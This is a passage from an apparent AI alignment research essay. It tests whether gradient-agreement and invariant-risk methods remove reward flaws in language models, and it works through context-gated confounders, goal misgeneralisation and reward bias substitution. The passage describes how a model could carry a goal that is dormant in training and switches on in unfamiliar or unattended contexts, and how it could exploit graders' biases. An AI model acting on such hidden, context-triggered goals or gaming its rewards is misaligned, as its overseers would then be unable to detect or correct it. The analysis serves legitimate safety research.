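Parascandolo and colleagues' inconsistency score does flag the bad solution. Raising $w_2$ and lowering $w_3$ by the same amount makes no difference in A, where the two features are identical, but ruins the fit in B, so the score is infinite. However, it is infinite for every setting of these three weights, including the clean one with $w_1 = 1$ and the others at zero, so it cannot distinguish the bad solution from the clean one.

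### Why the IRM penalty is zero as well

The practical IRM penalty asks whether rescaling the model's output would lower the loss in any context. For the trained model,

$$\frac{d}{ds}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[(s f - y)^2\big]\Big|_{s=1} = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(f-y)f\big] = 0$$

because $f = y$ everywhere. The clean predictor $f = u$ also has zero penalty, since $\mathbb{E}_e[-kz \cdot u] = 0$. But its loss is ½ in each context, and the loss of $u + kz$ is zero, so IRM positively prefers the model with the gated confounder. Solving the original constrained problem instead of the penalised one would not change this. Given the features $u$ and $kz$, the weights (1, 1) are the best possible in both contexts, which is what Arjovsky and colleagues require of an invariant predictor.

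Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that IRM and ordinary training converge to the same solution if the target depends on the complete input in the same way in every context and only the mix of inputs changes. This applies to the example because the cue is part of the input and $y = u + kz$ holds in both contexts. When Ahuja and colleagues built a version of the coloured-digits task with this structure, neither method clearly did better. On three versions where the target's relation to the complete input did change, IRM did much better in new contexts.

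Invariant learning looks for whatever reliably predicts the target, and when a model is trained on flawed rewards, the target already contains the flaw. If graders in the new context reward $u + 3z$, a model that learns $u + 3z$ predicts their rewards perfectly, so it is correct by the standard of this literature. It is wrong only by the standard of the developers, who wanted $u$.

### A gate that training has to build

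In the example the product $kz$ is ready-made, but a real network would have to construct it. This slows the gate down but doesn't make the two contexts disagree. We can model this by replacing $w_3$ with a product $ab$, where $b$ is the strength of a context detector and $a$ is how strongly its signal acts on $z$. While $w_2$ is zero, the push on $a$ is $b(1-ab)$ and the push on $b$ is $a(1-ab)$ in both contexts.

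If $a$ and $b$ start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, then after 20 steps $w_1$ is 0.88 while the gate $ab$ is still below 0.005. Developers who tested the model at this point would find that the gate had almost no effect, even with $k = 3$. By step 60, $w_1$ is 0.998 and the gate is 0.93. The gradients for $a$ and $b$ never conflicted between contexts during training.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse a related kind of build-up. They ask why further training on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Suppose that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions in the space of weights, and that the first updates avoid those directions. The gradient $g$ changes as the weights move, so after training time $t$ the displacement from the starting point $\theta^*$ is

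$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g(\theta^*) + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*) + O(t^3)$$

If the second term points into the sensitive directions, movement along them grows at least as fast as $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it grows at least as fast as $t^4$.

Their experiments support only part of this. On two small language models, a score for the overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. The score failed to do so for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small added matrices, and the curvature term itself took too much compute to calculate. The theory also applies best to a filter that is set up once and never updated. The AND-mask compares signs afresh at every step, so it could detect a conflict between contexts if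 curvature created one, but no such conflict arises with $a$ and $b$.

### Hiding the cue, or cutting its link to the grading

A defender of cancelling can reply that the gate exists only because the model had access to $k$. Without that cue, cancelling does what its advocates hope. The model is $f = w_1 u + w_2 z$, and the strict mask takes it to $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$. Its output is then $u$ in every context, old or new, and it no longer earns the reward that came from $kz$. Plain averaging gives the same result if the contexts supply equal amounts of data. If three quarters of the data come from A, averaging takes $w_2$ to 0.5, while the mask keeps it at zero.

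Much of the theory also deals with this situation, in which the model isn't given the context. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) notes that work on fairness often gives the model the context as an input, and focuses on cases where this is impossible or undesirable, such as data from a new hospital. Context is hard to hide from a language model, because a request to fix a function looks nothing like a request for advice. Hiding it partly gives only partial protection. If the model sees a noisy cue to the context that is right with probability $p$, both contexts push the gate towards a weight of $2p - 1$ on the gated confounder. That weight is 0.2 for a cue that is right 60% of the time, and 0.8 for one that is right 90% of the time.

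Removing the context from the model's internal representation, rather than from its input, can fail to prevent a context-specific goal. The pair $(u, kz)$ has the same distribution in A and B, so a classifier predicting the context from these two features would do no better than chance, even though the gate uses the context cue. Parascandolo and colleagues similarly explain that making the contexts indistinguishable to a classifier failed on their spirals because the network could do it using the shortcuts alone.

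Varying the cue widely, the other half of the defender's reply, does not help in the example if the grading varies with the cue. With four contexts at $k = -3, -1, 1, 3$ and the same rule $y = u + kz$, the pushes on $w_3$ are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the contexts still agree on the gate. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) contains a comparable result for a simplified form of IRM on a problem with two binary features. The method relied on the unreliable feature even more than ordinary training did, and adding any number of similar contexts did not change the solution it selected.

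Varying the cue independently of the grading does work. Let $s$ be +1 when the graders favour the user's view and −1 when they oppose it, so that $y = u + sz$, and train on all four combinations of $s$ and $k$. The push on $w_2$ is $s$ and the push on $w_3$ is $sk$. Each is positive in two combinations and negative in the other two, so both cancel, and the model ends at $f = u$ even though $k$ is still available to it. For the assistant with two flawed rewards, this would mean sending some coding answers to human raters and applying automatic checks to some chat answers, until nothing in a prompt predicted who or what would grade it. That takes some knowledge of where the flaws come from, though less than finding each flaw would.

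### Agreement depends on the coordinates

Even without a cue, the success of the mask depended on a lucky choice of weights. One weight controlled the intended signal and another the confounder, and a network has no obligation to divide them up like this. Rotate the first two coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$p = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad q = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The model can still compute the same functions with the same losses, but its weights now multiply the mixtures $(u+z)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-z)/\sqrt2$. When the cue is present, the initial pushes are as follows.

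| Push at the start | $p$ | $q$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | +1.41 | 0 | +1 |
| Context B | 0 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Average | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1 |
| AND-mask, $\tau = 1$ | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The average is the same update as before in different coordinates. The strict mask, however, now blocks the intended feature too for one step and lets through only the gated confounder. The model can learn the intended feature afterward only because it learns the gate in that step, which raises $w_3$ above zero. After that step, the pushes on $p$ are $(2 - w_3)/\sqrt2$ and $w_3/\sqrt2$, which are both positive, and those on $q$ are the same two numbers in the opposite order. Training then proceeds to $u + kz$ as before.

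If the developers hide the cue, no gate can release the block, so the model stays at zero and learns nothing. With a rotation of 30 degrees instead of 45, one mixed weight can move until the push from B reaches zero. Training then stops at $w_1 \approx 0.32$ and $w_2 \approx 0.18$, where the model has learned little of the intended signal and some of the confounder has returned. *SAND-mask* (2021), which proposes a variant of the AND-mask, calls getting stuck like this a "deadzone" and suggests a lower threshold, combined with a weighting by how similar the gradients' sizes are. Lowering the ordinary mask's threshold to 0.5 would not fix the 45-degree case, because the block would return after one step.

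Rules based on inner products between whole gradients give the same answer in any rotated coordinates, and so does IRM, which uses only the model's outputs. Rules that treat each parameter separately have the weakness, and so do common optimisers. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimiser rotation equivariant if rotating the parameters rotates its path in the same way. Gradient descent has this property, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, lacks it because it rescales each parameter's step separately. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) says that Adam and descent that uses only the gradient's signs are invariant only to reordering the parameters.

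Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that no rule applying a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of a gradient produces equivalent updates before and after such rotations. The theorem does not strictly cover the AND-mask, which combines several gradients, but the AND-mask fails in the same way in the 45-degree example. Singh also measured the effect in transformers, the networks behind language models. Part of a transformer uses two weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both doesn't change what the model computes. Two copies that differed only by such a rotation stayed equivalent throughout training with gradient descent. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end their products differed by 56%.

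A mask probably works better in a network's ordinary coordinates than in random ones. Singh cites earlier work in which Adam trained transformers less well after a random rotation of their parameters, and Parascandolo and colleagues cite evidence that parameters interact only weakly by the end of training. But neither finding suggests that individual parameters separate what developers intended from what they didn't.

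### Weights that no training context touches

Some of what a network learned before reward-based training may be inactive in every context used for rewards. The example could include a fourth feature, $(k^2 - 1)z$, with a weight $c$ left over from pretraining. The feature is zero when $k$ is +1 or −1, so it has no effect on behaviour in A or B. Neither context produces a gradient for $c$, so an agreement rule has nothing to cancel. At $k = 3$ the feature equals $8z$, and if $c$ is 0.5, the output becomes $u + 7z$.

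For linear models this preservation is exact. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, set out a known result for gradient descent that starts from pretrained weights $\theta_S$ and fits a new task with true weights $\theta_T$ perfectly. It ends at

$$\gamma = P_\perp \theta_S + P_\parallel \theta_T$$

where $P_\parallel$ picks out the part of a weight vector that the new training inputs can detect, and $P_\perp$ picks out the rest. The undetected part of the old weights survives unchanged. All the remaining error on the new task comes from it.

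In a deep network the separation is less complete, because inactive features share parameters with active ones and training disturbs them indirectly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how slow this can be. Small transformers were trained on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps they still represented a deleted rule as equivalent to its permitted synonyms and could use it to predict what came next. The time to suppress the behaviour grew as $1/\eta$ and the time to lose the representation as $1/\eta^2$, so halving the learning rate $\eta$ doubles the first and quadruples the second. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

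Training pushed against the deleted rules in that experiment because using them raised the loss, but it puts no such pressure on a confounder that is inactive in every training context. Weight decay still acts on such a confounder, since it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Luo and colleagues found that decay made representations disappear faster. Parascandolo and colleagues got their most robust results by combining the AND-mask with penalties on large weights, which helped suppress neurons that happened to be tuned to the shortcuts before training began. But decay is slow at the settings typical of a short final stage. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps remove about 0.1% of an otherwise untouched weight.

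### When the data are already fitted

Agreement rules compare gradients, which vanish once a model fits all its data. Parascandolo and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, a network that has learned spurious patterns by the time its loss is low will not go on to learn the invariant ones. A confounder that a model picks up before cancelling begins can therefore become permanent.

The IRM penalty shrinks for the same reason. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the losses of all training contexts sum to at most $\delta$, the penalty in each context is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how sharply the gradient can change. A low loss therefore guarantees a low penalty, however the model reached that loss. They propose computing the penalty for each example and extrapolating it to more extreme mixtures of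 the contexts, which improved results on four image datasets. This method would not detect $u + kz$, because that model fits every example, so its penalty is zero in any mixture.

Wald and colleagues observed this fading when they trained linear classifiers on 800 examples from one context and 100 from another, using IRM, V-REx and three other methods. With few input dimensions, these methods were much more robust to the confounder than ordinary training. As the number of dimensions increased, every model came to fit the training data perfectly and the advantage shrank, until IRM was practically identical to ordinary training. A two-stage procedure avoided this by fitting one classifier per context on part of the data, then using the rest to choose how to combine the two under an invariance constraint. The held-out data helped because the models had memorised noise, but such data would not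 help with $u + kz$, which fits fresh data from A and B just as well.

Language models trained by reward seldom fit all their training data, but a similar problem arises in GRPO. It scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same prompt, so when all of them earn full marks, the scores are zero and the prompt stops contributing to the reward gradient. This happens whether the attempts solved the problem or all exploited the same flaw in the checker.

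### Blocked pressure moves to other features

Blocking one way to earn a reward leaves the other ways available. In the example, once the model has learned $u$, the reward it is still missing is $kz$, and the push on any further feature $h$ is $\mathbb{E}_e[kz \cdot h]$. Agreement rules will keep every feature that correlates positively with the user's view in A and negatively in B. The product $kz$ fits this pattern exactly, but a tone or phrasing correlated with $kz$ would also pass.

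Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this kind of displacement in a language model, using a penalty on a known bias instead of gradient agreement. To counter reward models' tendency to favour long answers, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted $\lambda$ points of reward for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in the answer. They used four random seeds at each of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so anyone who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the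 penalty a success.

The runs without a penalty kept the original confidence and accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident. That is plausible, but shorter answers could also lose accuracy for other reasons. The experiment used one small model and one reward model. How often the model gave in to users' objections did not change significantly, so the pressure did not affect every available bias.

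Another of their results is closer to the $kz$ example. They applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models. On a benchmark of open-ended instructions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now *penalised* length, three of them by more than they had originally rewarded it. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, all five rewarded length. The bias that looked almost absent in the pooled data was present in both settings with opposite signs, and a model that could tell mathematics from open-ended instructions could exploit it in each.

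Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. They construct four starting models for which all such scores are identical, but training with the corrected reward leads to four different outcomes, from a clean success to a harmful substitution. Measuring the models' outputs before and after the correction does distinguish these cases, if the measurements include the feature the pressure moved to. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough information to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

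## What theorems say about contexts outside training

The gated confounder $u + kz$ got through because the rewards themselves contained the flaw. A fairer test of premise 3 gives the model a correct target, so that the confounders are only features that happen to accompany it in the training contexts. Theorems about invariant risk minimisation (IRM) address whether a model that treats all the training contexts alike under those conditions will treat a new context the same way. Their answer is fairly clear for linear models and much less reassuring for other models.

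### One context for each dimension of confounding

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from a simple model of the data. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every context, and two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

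The invariant features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every context. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ are the confounders, and their average $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the context. The features reach the learner only as an input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, which mixes the two groups without losing information. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ contexts, with each example labelled by context. The best predictor that uses $z_c$ alone is the *optimal invariant predictor*, and its error is the same in every context however the confounders vary.

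For linear models, whether IRM removes the confounders $z_e$ depends on whether the number of training contexts, $E$, exceeds the confounders' dimension, $d_e$. If $E > d_e$ and the contexts are not specially aligned, every useful solution of the full IRM problem ignores $z_e$. If $E \le d_e$ and the averages $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some solution uses the confounders and has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective.

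The assistant with two flawed rewards illustrates the second case. The label is whether an answer really helps. The confounders are how closely the answer matches the visible tests and how far it agrees with the person, each with variance 1. In coding, $\mu_e = (2, 0)$, so answers that match the tests tend to be good and agreement is uninformative. In chat, $\mu_e = (0, 2)$, so the roles are swapped. Neither confounder has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does. Along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the average is $\sqrt2$ in both contexts, so the best coefficient on the combination is the same in both. The example also has one invariant feature, with average 1 and variance 1, and a new context with $\mu_e = (-2, 0)$, where answers that match the tests tend to be bad. This gives the following error rates.

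| Predictor | Coding | Chat | New context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of the confounders only | 8% | 8% | 92% |
| Invariant feature and the sum | 4% | 4% | 72% |

All three predictors satisfy IRM's constraint in coding and chat, and IRM selects the third because it has the lowest training error. If training had included the new context, no combination of the confounders would have had the same average in all three contexts, and only the first predictor would have satisfied the constraint. A strict AND-mask would do better than IRM here if the network had a separate weight for each confounder, because each context would change only one of those weights. But if the network had a single weight for the confounders' sum, which might represent something like "the grader will approve of this", both contexts would increase that weight and the mask would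 allow the update.

In the general case, Rosenfeld and colleagues find such a combination by solving $p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2 \tilde\mu$ for a direction $p$ and a constant $\tilde\mu$ that satisfy the equation in every training context. When $\tilde\mu$ is large enough, a predictor that uses *only* environmental features has a lower error than the optimal invariant predictor, as in the second row of the table. In their simulations with randomly drawn contexts and unit variance, such a predictor existed until the number of contexts was close to $d_e$ minus the number of invariant features.

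Another experiment trained IRM on data with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six contexts, IRM behaved much like ordinary training and failed badly when that relation was reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, as the theorem predicts. Even these results required careful tuning of the penalty and the learning rate, because training often collapsed to the solution ordinary training finds.

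Language models may have too few training contexts to rule out every confounder. If each of the 21 kinds of task on which NVIDIA trained its smaller model is a separate context, together they could rule out at most 20 dimensions of confounding. Nobody knows how many dimensions the flaws in such rewards have, but length, tone, formatting, stated confidence and the habits of each automatic checker would quickly add up to 20. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than contexts.

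### A predictor that is invariant only near the training contexts

The linear result fits the intuition that each extra context removes one way of going wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this intuition fails for non-linear models by constructing a predictor that behaves well wherever training can check. Draw a ball around the average confounder values for each label in each training context, so that there are two balls per context. With $\sigma_e = 1$, the predictor's features are

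$$\Phi(x) = \begin{cases} (z_c,\ 0) & \text{if } z_e \text{ is within } \sqrt{\epsilon\, d_e} \text{ of some } \pm\mu_e \\ (z_c,\ z_e) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is any number above 1. Inside the balls this is the optimal invariant predictor. Outside them it becomes the ordinary predictor, the one that minimises the average training loss and uses every confounder that helps. In the terms used for the assistant, it has a context detector for "none of the places I was trained", and the detector switches the confounders on.

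The balls can contain almost all the training data because random points in many dimensions lie at nearly the same distance from their centre. With 1,000 environmental dimensions, a typical input is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the centre of its own ball, give or take 0.7. With $\epsilon = 1.5$ the ball has a radius of 38.7. The theorem bounds the fraction of training inputs outside the balls by

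$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right) = e^{-31.25} \approx 3 \times 10^{-14}$$

There is about a 3% chance that this predictor differs from the invariant one on even one of a trillion training inputs. The IRM penalty is smaller still, since it shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$. V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between contexts, does no better. If it compares error rates, their variance is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$.

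Now take a new context whose average is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ from the centre of every ball. The fraction of its inputs that fall inside any ball is at most

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$$

With 10 training contexts and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.0005, so the predictor matches the ordinary one on at least 99.95% of the new inputs. The predictor gets more than 97% of the answers wrong if the confounders' relation to the label has also reversed strongly enough and the training contexts were similar enough for the ordinary predictor to do reasonably well in each.

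A distance of $(\sqrt{1.5} + 3)\sqrt{1000} \approx 134$ is a large shift, 4.2 standard deviations in every dimension, but the bound is very loose. If a context's average is 30 away from a ball's centre, the squared distance of an input from that centre is about $30^2 + 1000 = 1900$, with a standard deviation of 75. The ball only includes inputs with a squared distance of up to 1,500, so even with 20 balls, fewer than one input in a million would fall inside. A shift of just under one standard deviation per dimension is therefore enough to switch the confounders on almost everywhere.

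The theorem proves that this predictor exists and that the penalties do not distinguish it from a good one, but not that gradient descent finds it. There is some reason to doubt that training would produce it directly. The network would have to measure its distance from 20 centres to change its behaviour on inputs that never occur in training, which would bring practically no benefit during training. Something similar is more likely to arise if a network uses the confounders everywhere at first and training then suppresses that use only on the kinds of input where it does harm.

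The theorem also concerns penalties rather than gradient masks. Its reasoning partly applies to masks, because a mask would not change parameters that affect only behaviour outside the balls, like the inactive pretrained weights described earlier.

### When invariance does extend

Some assumption has to connect the new context with the old ones. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that without such an assumption, adding one completely irrelevant context could defeat a guarantee. They therefore consider contexts that vary with a parameter $\theta$, such as the reliability of a colour cue, and ask whether a predictor that is invariant across some values of $\theta$ is invariant across all of them.

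Even if the data change continuously between contexts, a predictor that is invariant across the training contexts may not be invariant elsewhere. In one constructed family, the data change continuously as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1, but training on *every* context with $\theta$ below ¼ still allows predictors that are invariant only in that range, because the family changes direction later. If the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. In that case, with finitely many possible inputs, almost any two contexts are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. This result applies to the full IRM problem, in which the classifier on top of the features can be any function. For the simplified version that people can train in practice, the corresponding guarantee assumes infinitely many training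 contexts.

Full and simplified IRM can perform differently even in tiny examples. In the earlier problem with two binary features, the reliable feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the unreliable one matches it 80% of the time in one training context and 75% in the other. When the unreliable feature's match rate fell to 10%, the loss was 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for simplified IRM. Simplified IRM did worse because its constraint allows extra solutions that are not invariant, and one of them fits the training data better. A shortage of contexts was not the cause, since two are enough to identify the right invariant predictors in this family.

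The bound Yoshida and Slavakis proved on the simplified penalty is most troubling when the training contexts are similar. Confounders can then fit all of these contexts and keep the penalty low, and the penalty may become large only in a new context.

A model can learn a real invariance that is still the wrong one to use. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that each predict the label equally well in every context where they are present. Feature 2, however, becomes rarer as $\theta$ increases. If feature 2 is more common than feature 1 in all the training contexts, IRM produces a predictor that uses only feature 2. As $\theta$ approaches the end of its range, feature 2 is almost never present, and the predictor does no better than one that always outputs zero. An assistant might similarly learn a sound way of helping that depends on user feedback, and have no basis for deciding what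 to do when there is no user.

They also object that the construction with balls relies on training contexts that barely overlap, so the model can in effect memorise them. This is a fair point about many datasets, but it is less reassuring for an assistant trained on coding and chat, because almost any prompt makes it obvious which of the two it came from.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, replace the simplified constraint with one that works in a wider range of linear problems. IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same in every context, and their method, MRI, requires the same of the average output for a given label. In its practical form, the average of the output times the label, $\mathbb{E}_e[f y]$, must be equal across contexts. For a linear predictor with weights $a$ on the invariant features $z_c$ and $b$ on the confounders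 $z_e$,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f y] = a^\top\, \mathbb{E}_e[y\,z_c] + b^\top\, \mathbb{E}_e[y\,z_e]$$

The first term is the same in every context, so the second must be too. Therefore $b$ is orthogonal to every difference between the contexts' vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[y\,z_e]$. If there are $d_e$ confounder dimensions and more than $d_e$ contexts in general position, those differences span the whole confounder space, so $b = 0$.

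This proof does not need the binary labels and Gaussian noise that Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed, and it gives a problem with a single solution, whereas simplified IRM had several. But it needs just as many contexts. In the coding and chat example, MRI would also accept the sum of the two confounders until a third context was added. The proof also assumes that labels and invariant features are distributed identically in all contexts, which seems unlikely for coding and chat. MRI also cannot remove a flaw that is part of the target, since for $f = y = u + kz$ the average product is 2 in both training contexts.

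For non-linear models, Huh and Baidya's *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* gives experiments instead of a proof. In one, a network had to classify images made of two overlaid wave patterns, where the coarse pattern was a reliable cue and the fine one was a confounder. In a new context, ordinary training scored 50%, IRM with the usual penalty 52% and MRI 85%, close to the 86% of a network trained on data without the confounder. But on two datasets of natural images, neither IRM nor MRI did significantly better than ordinary training. Huh and Baidya suggest this is because both methods need contexts whose data overlap substantially.

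A different sort of guarantee drops invariance and treats contexts as a random sample. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, suppose that some distribution $\mathcal{P}$ generates contexts, and that at least one available model has a tolerable error in all of them. They ask how many sampled contexts a learner needs to find a model $h$ with

$$\Pr_{e \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\operatorname{err}_e(h) \le \tau\big] \ge 1 - \gamma$$

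so that its error is at most $\tau$ in all but a fraction $\gamma$ of contexts. Choosing the model whose *worst* error over the sampled contexts is lowest is enough. The number of contexts it needs grows at most roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class of models can produce, and is much smaller when the contexts resemble each other.

This is the most useful positive theorem for developers, because it requires no causal story and they can try to satisfy its main assumption by sampling contexts widely. But the VC dimension of a large network is so large that the general bound gives no practical number for a language model. The guarantee also covers only contexts drawn from the same distribution as the training contexts. Suppose developers draw their training contexts from the tasks people gave an assistant last year. That distribution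 does not include situations in which the assistant runs unattended for a week with new powers, and a context-gated goal would do the most damage in situations of that sort. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) describes a condition behind guarantees of this general kind, having sufficient and diverse training domains, as impractical.

### Several goals behind the same behaviour

All these results concern predictors, and low error in a new context is not the same as a shared objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) deals with goals directly. It is mainly about training a system to report what it believes, but one of its lemmas applies to any training objective.

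They represent a goal as a utility function, which scores outcomes, and an agent as something that selects a policy for each context. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of contexts, with respect to a goal, if its policy is optimal for that goal in each of them. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ another goal and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of training contexts. Training is *ambiguous* between the two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both:

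$$\arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[U] = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[\tilde U] \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

The other goal, $\tilde U$, *substantially diverges* from $U$ if there is some context where every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$. Formally, *goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent is robustly capable with respect to $U$ in the training contexts, but in the new contexts is robustly capable with respect to some $\tilde U$ while doing very badly on $U$.

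The second part separates a wrong goal from incompetence, so an agent that merely becomes incompetent in a new context has not misgeneralised its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide some evidence for this distinction. They trained agents in small games where the intended goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese, usually coincides with a proxy, such as reaching the corner where the cheese normally is. In levels where the two differed, agents that did poorly at the intended goal tended to apply their skills to the proxy instead and do well at it, although it had never been used as a reward.

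Friedl and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that if a training procedure may output any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$, and training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, then the procedure may output an agent whose goal misgeneralises. Their proof considers an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ optimally everywhere. Because training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for $U$ in all the training contexts, so the procedure may output it. But $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$, so there is a new context where the agent does very badly by $U$.

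Whenever the agent can recognise a new context, $\tilde U$ can be a goal that equals $U$ in the training contexts and differs from it elsewhere, as in the example of the predictor with the balls. More training contexts make such goals rarer or more contrived, but cannot eliminate them while any recognisable context is missing. Some of these goals aren't contrived. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the agent could be predicting whether the code works or whether the engineer would think it works. The two differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

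That example assumes labels without mistakes, but cancelling is meant for flawed rewards, which contain them. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for this case. If an agent can predict an evaluator's mistakes during training from what it sees, then under some technical conditions *every* robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own honest one. In the example with $u + kz$, a model can tell the direction of the graders' bias from the cue, so any model that earns full reward has to share that bias.

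Cancelling can therefore work only by stopping the model from earning some of the reward. A model that ended at $f = u$ would no longer be robustly capable with respect to the training reward, so neither the theorem nor the lemma would apply to it. Cancelling could succeed this way, but the gated confounder showed that agreement rules do not reliably produce such a model.

### Whether training is indifferent between goals

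Lemma 1 depends almost entirely on the assumption that training may output *any* robustly capable agent. Given this assumption, finding one bad agent among them is enough to prove the conclusion. The later theorems in the paper state the assumption as indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define in terms of knowledge. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either one. They give the example of a strategy that keeps training until the agent passes a threshold of capability, which is *not* indifferent because it rules out agents below the threshold.

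On this definition, a training run could strongly and consistently favour the intended goal and still count as indifferent, as long as nobody had established that it did. The lemma also does not distinguish a procedure that produces a misgeneralising agent once in a million runs from one that does so every time. It is good evidence against a guarantee based only on optimal behaviour in training, but it gives no reason to think that misgeneralisation is likely.

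The optimistic case for cancelling depends on the lemma's indifference assumption being false. Gradient descent reaches some solutions much more easily than others, and one shared objective might be simpler or quicker to learn than a set of gated ones. Cancelling also affects agents that behave identically in different ways, because its effect depends on how the weights produce the behaviour. If developers understood these biases well enough to exclude every misgeneralising agent, the assumption would be false and the lemma's conclusion would not follow.

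However, a preference has to favor the right solution, and the training contexts may not contain enough information to ensure that it does. Wald and colleagues prove a theorem about what learners can find, not only that a bad solution exists. Their data have a core signal along one direction and a confounder along another, and the strength $\theta$ of the confounder differs between two training contexts. By Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, two contexts are enough for one dimension of confounding, but that count assumes unlimited data. Wald and colleagues consider limited data, with many more dimensions than examples.

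In that setting, there are cases where an invariant classifier separates all the training examples correctly, but no learning rule can reliably find it. With probability at least 99%, any rule whose classifier separates the examples by a definite margin has an error of at least 50% for some $\theta$ between −1 and 1. Many classifiers fit the data perfectly, and the data can't be used to tell which one is invariant. The two-stage procedure described earlier succeeds in the same cases because it does not require a perfect fit.

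The proof depends on choosing the core and confounding directions at random, so that the learner has no prior information about which is which. Wald and colleagues acknowledge that without this, a rule could always output the correct direction. The theorem therefore does not apply to a learner with a suitable bias, but that bias would have to come from outside the two training contexts. For a language model, the obvious source is pretraining, which gives it many concepts before the first reward, including concepts of what people want and of what graders reward.

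## Why training might still favour one shared objective

The theorems don't rule out a learner with the right bias, and pretraining is only one possible source of that bias. If gradient descent itself favours one shared objective over separate context-gated goals, cancelling confounders only has to strengthen an existing tendency. That would support the claim that a confounder-free objective is likely, but not that cancelling guarantees one.

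### Shared patterns get a larger push

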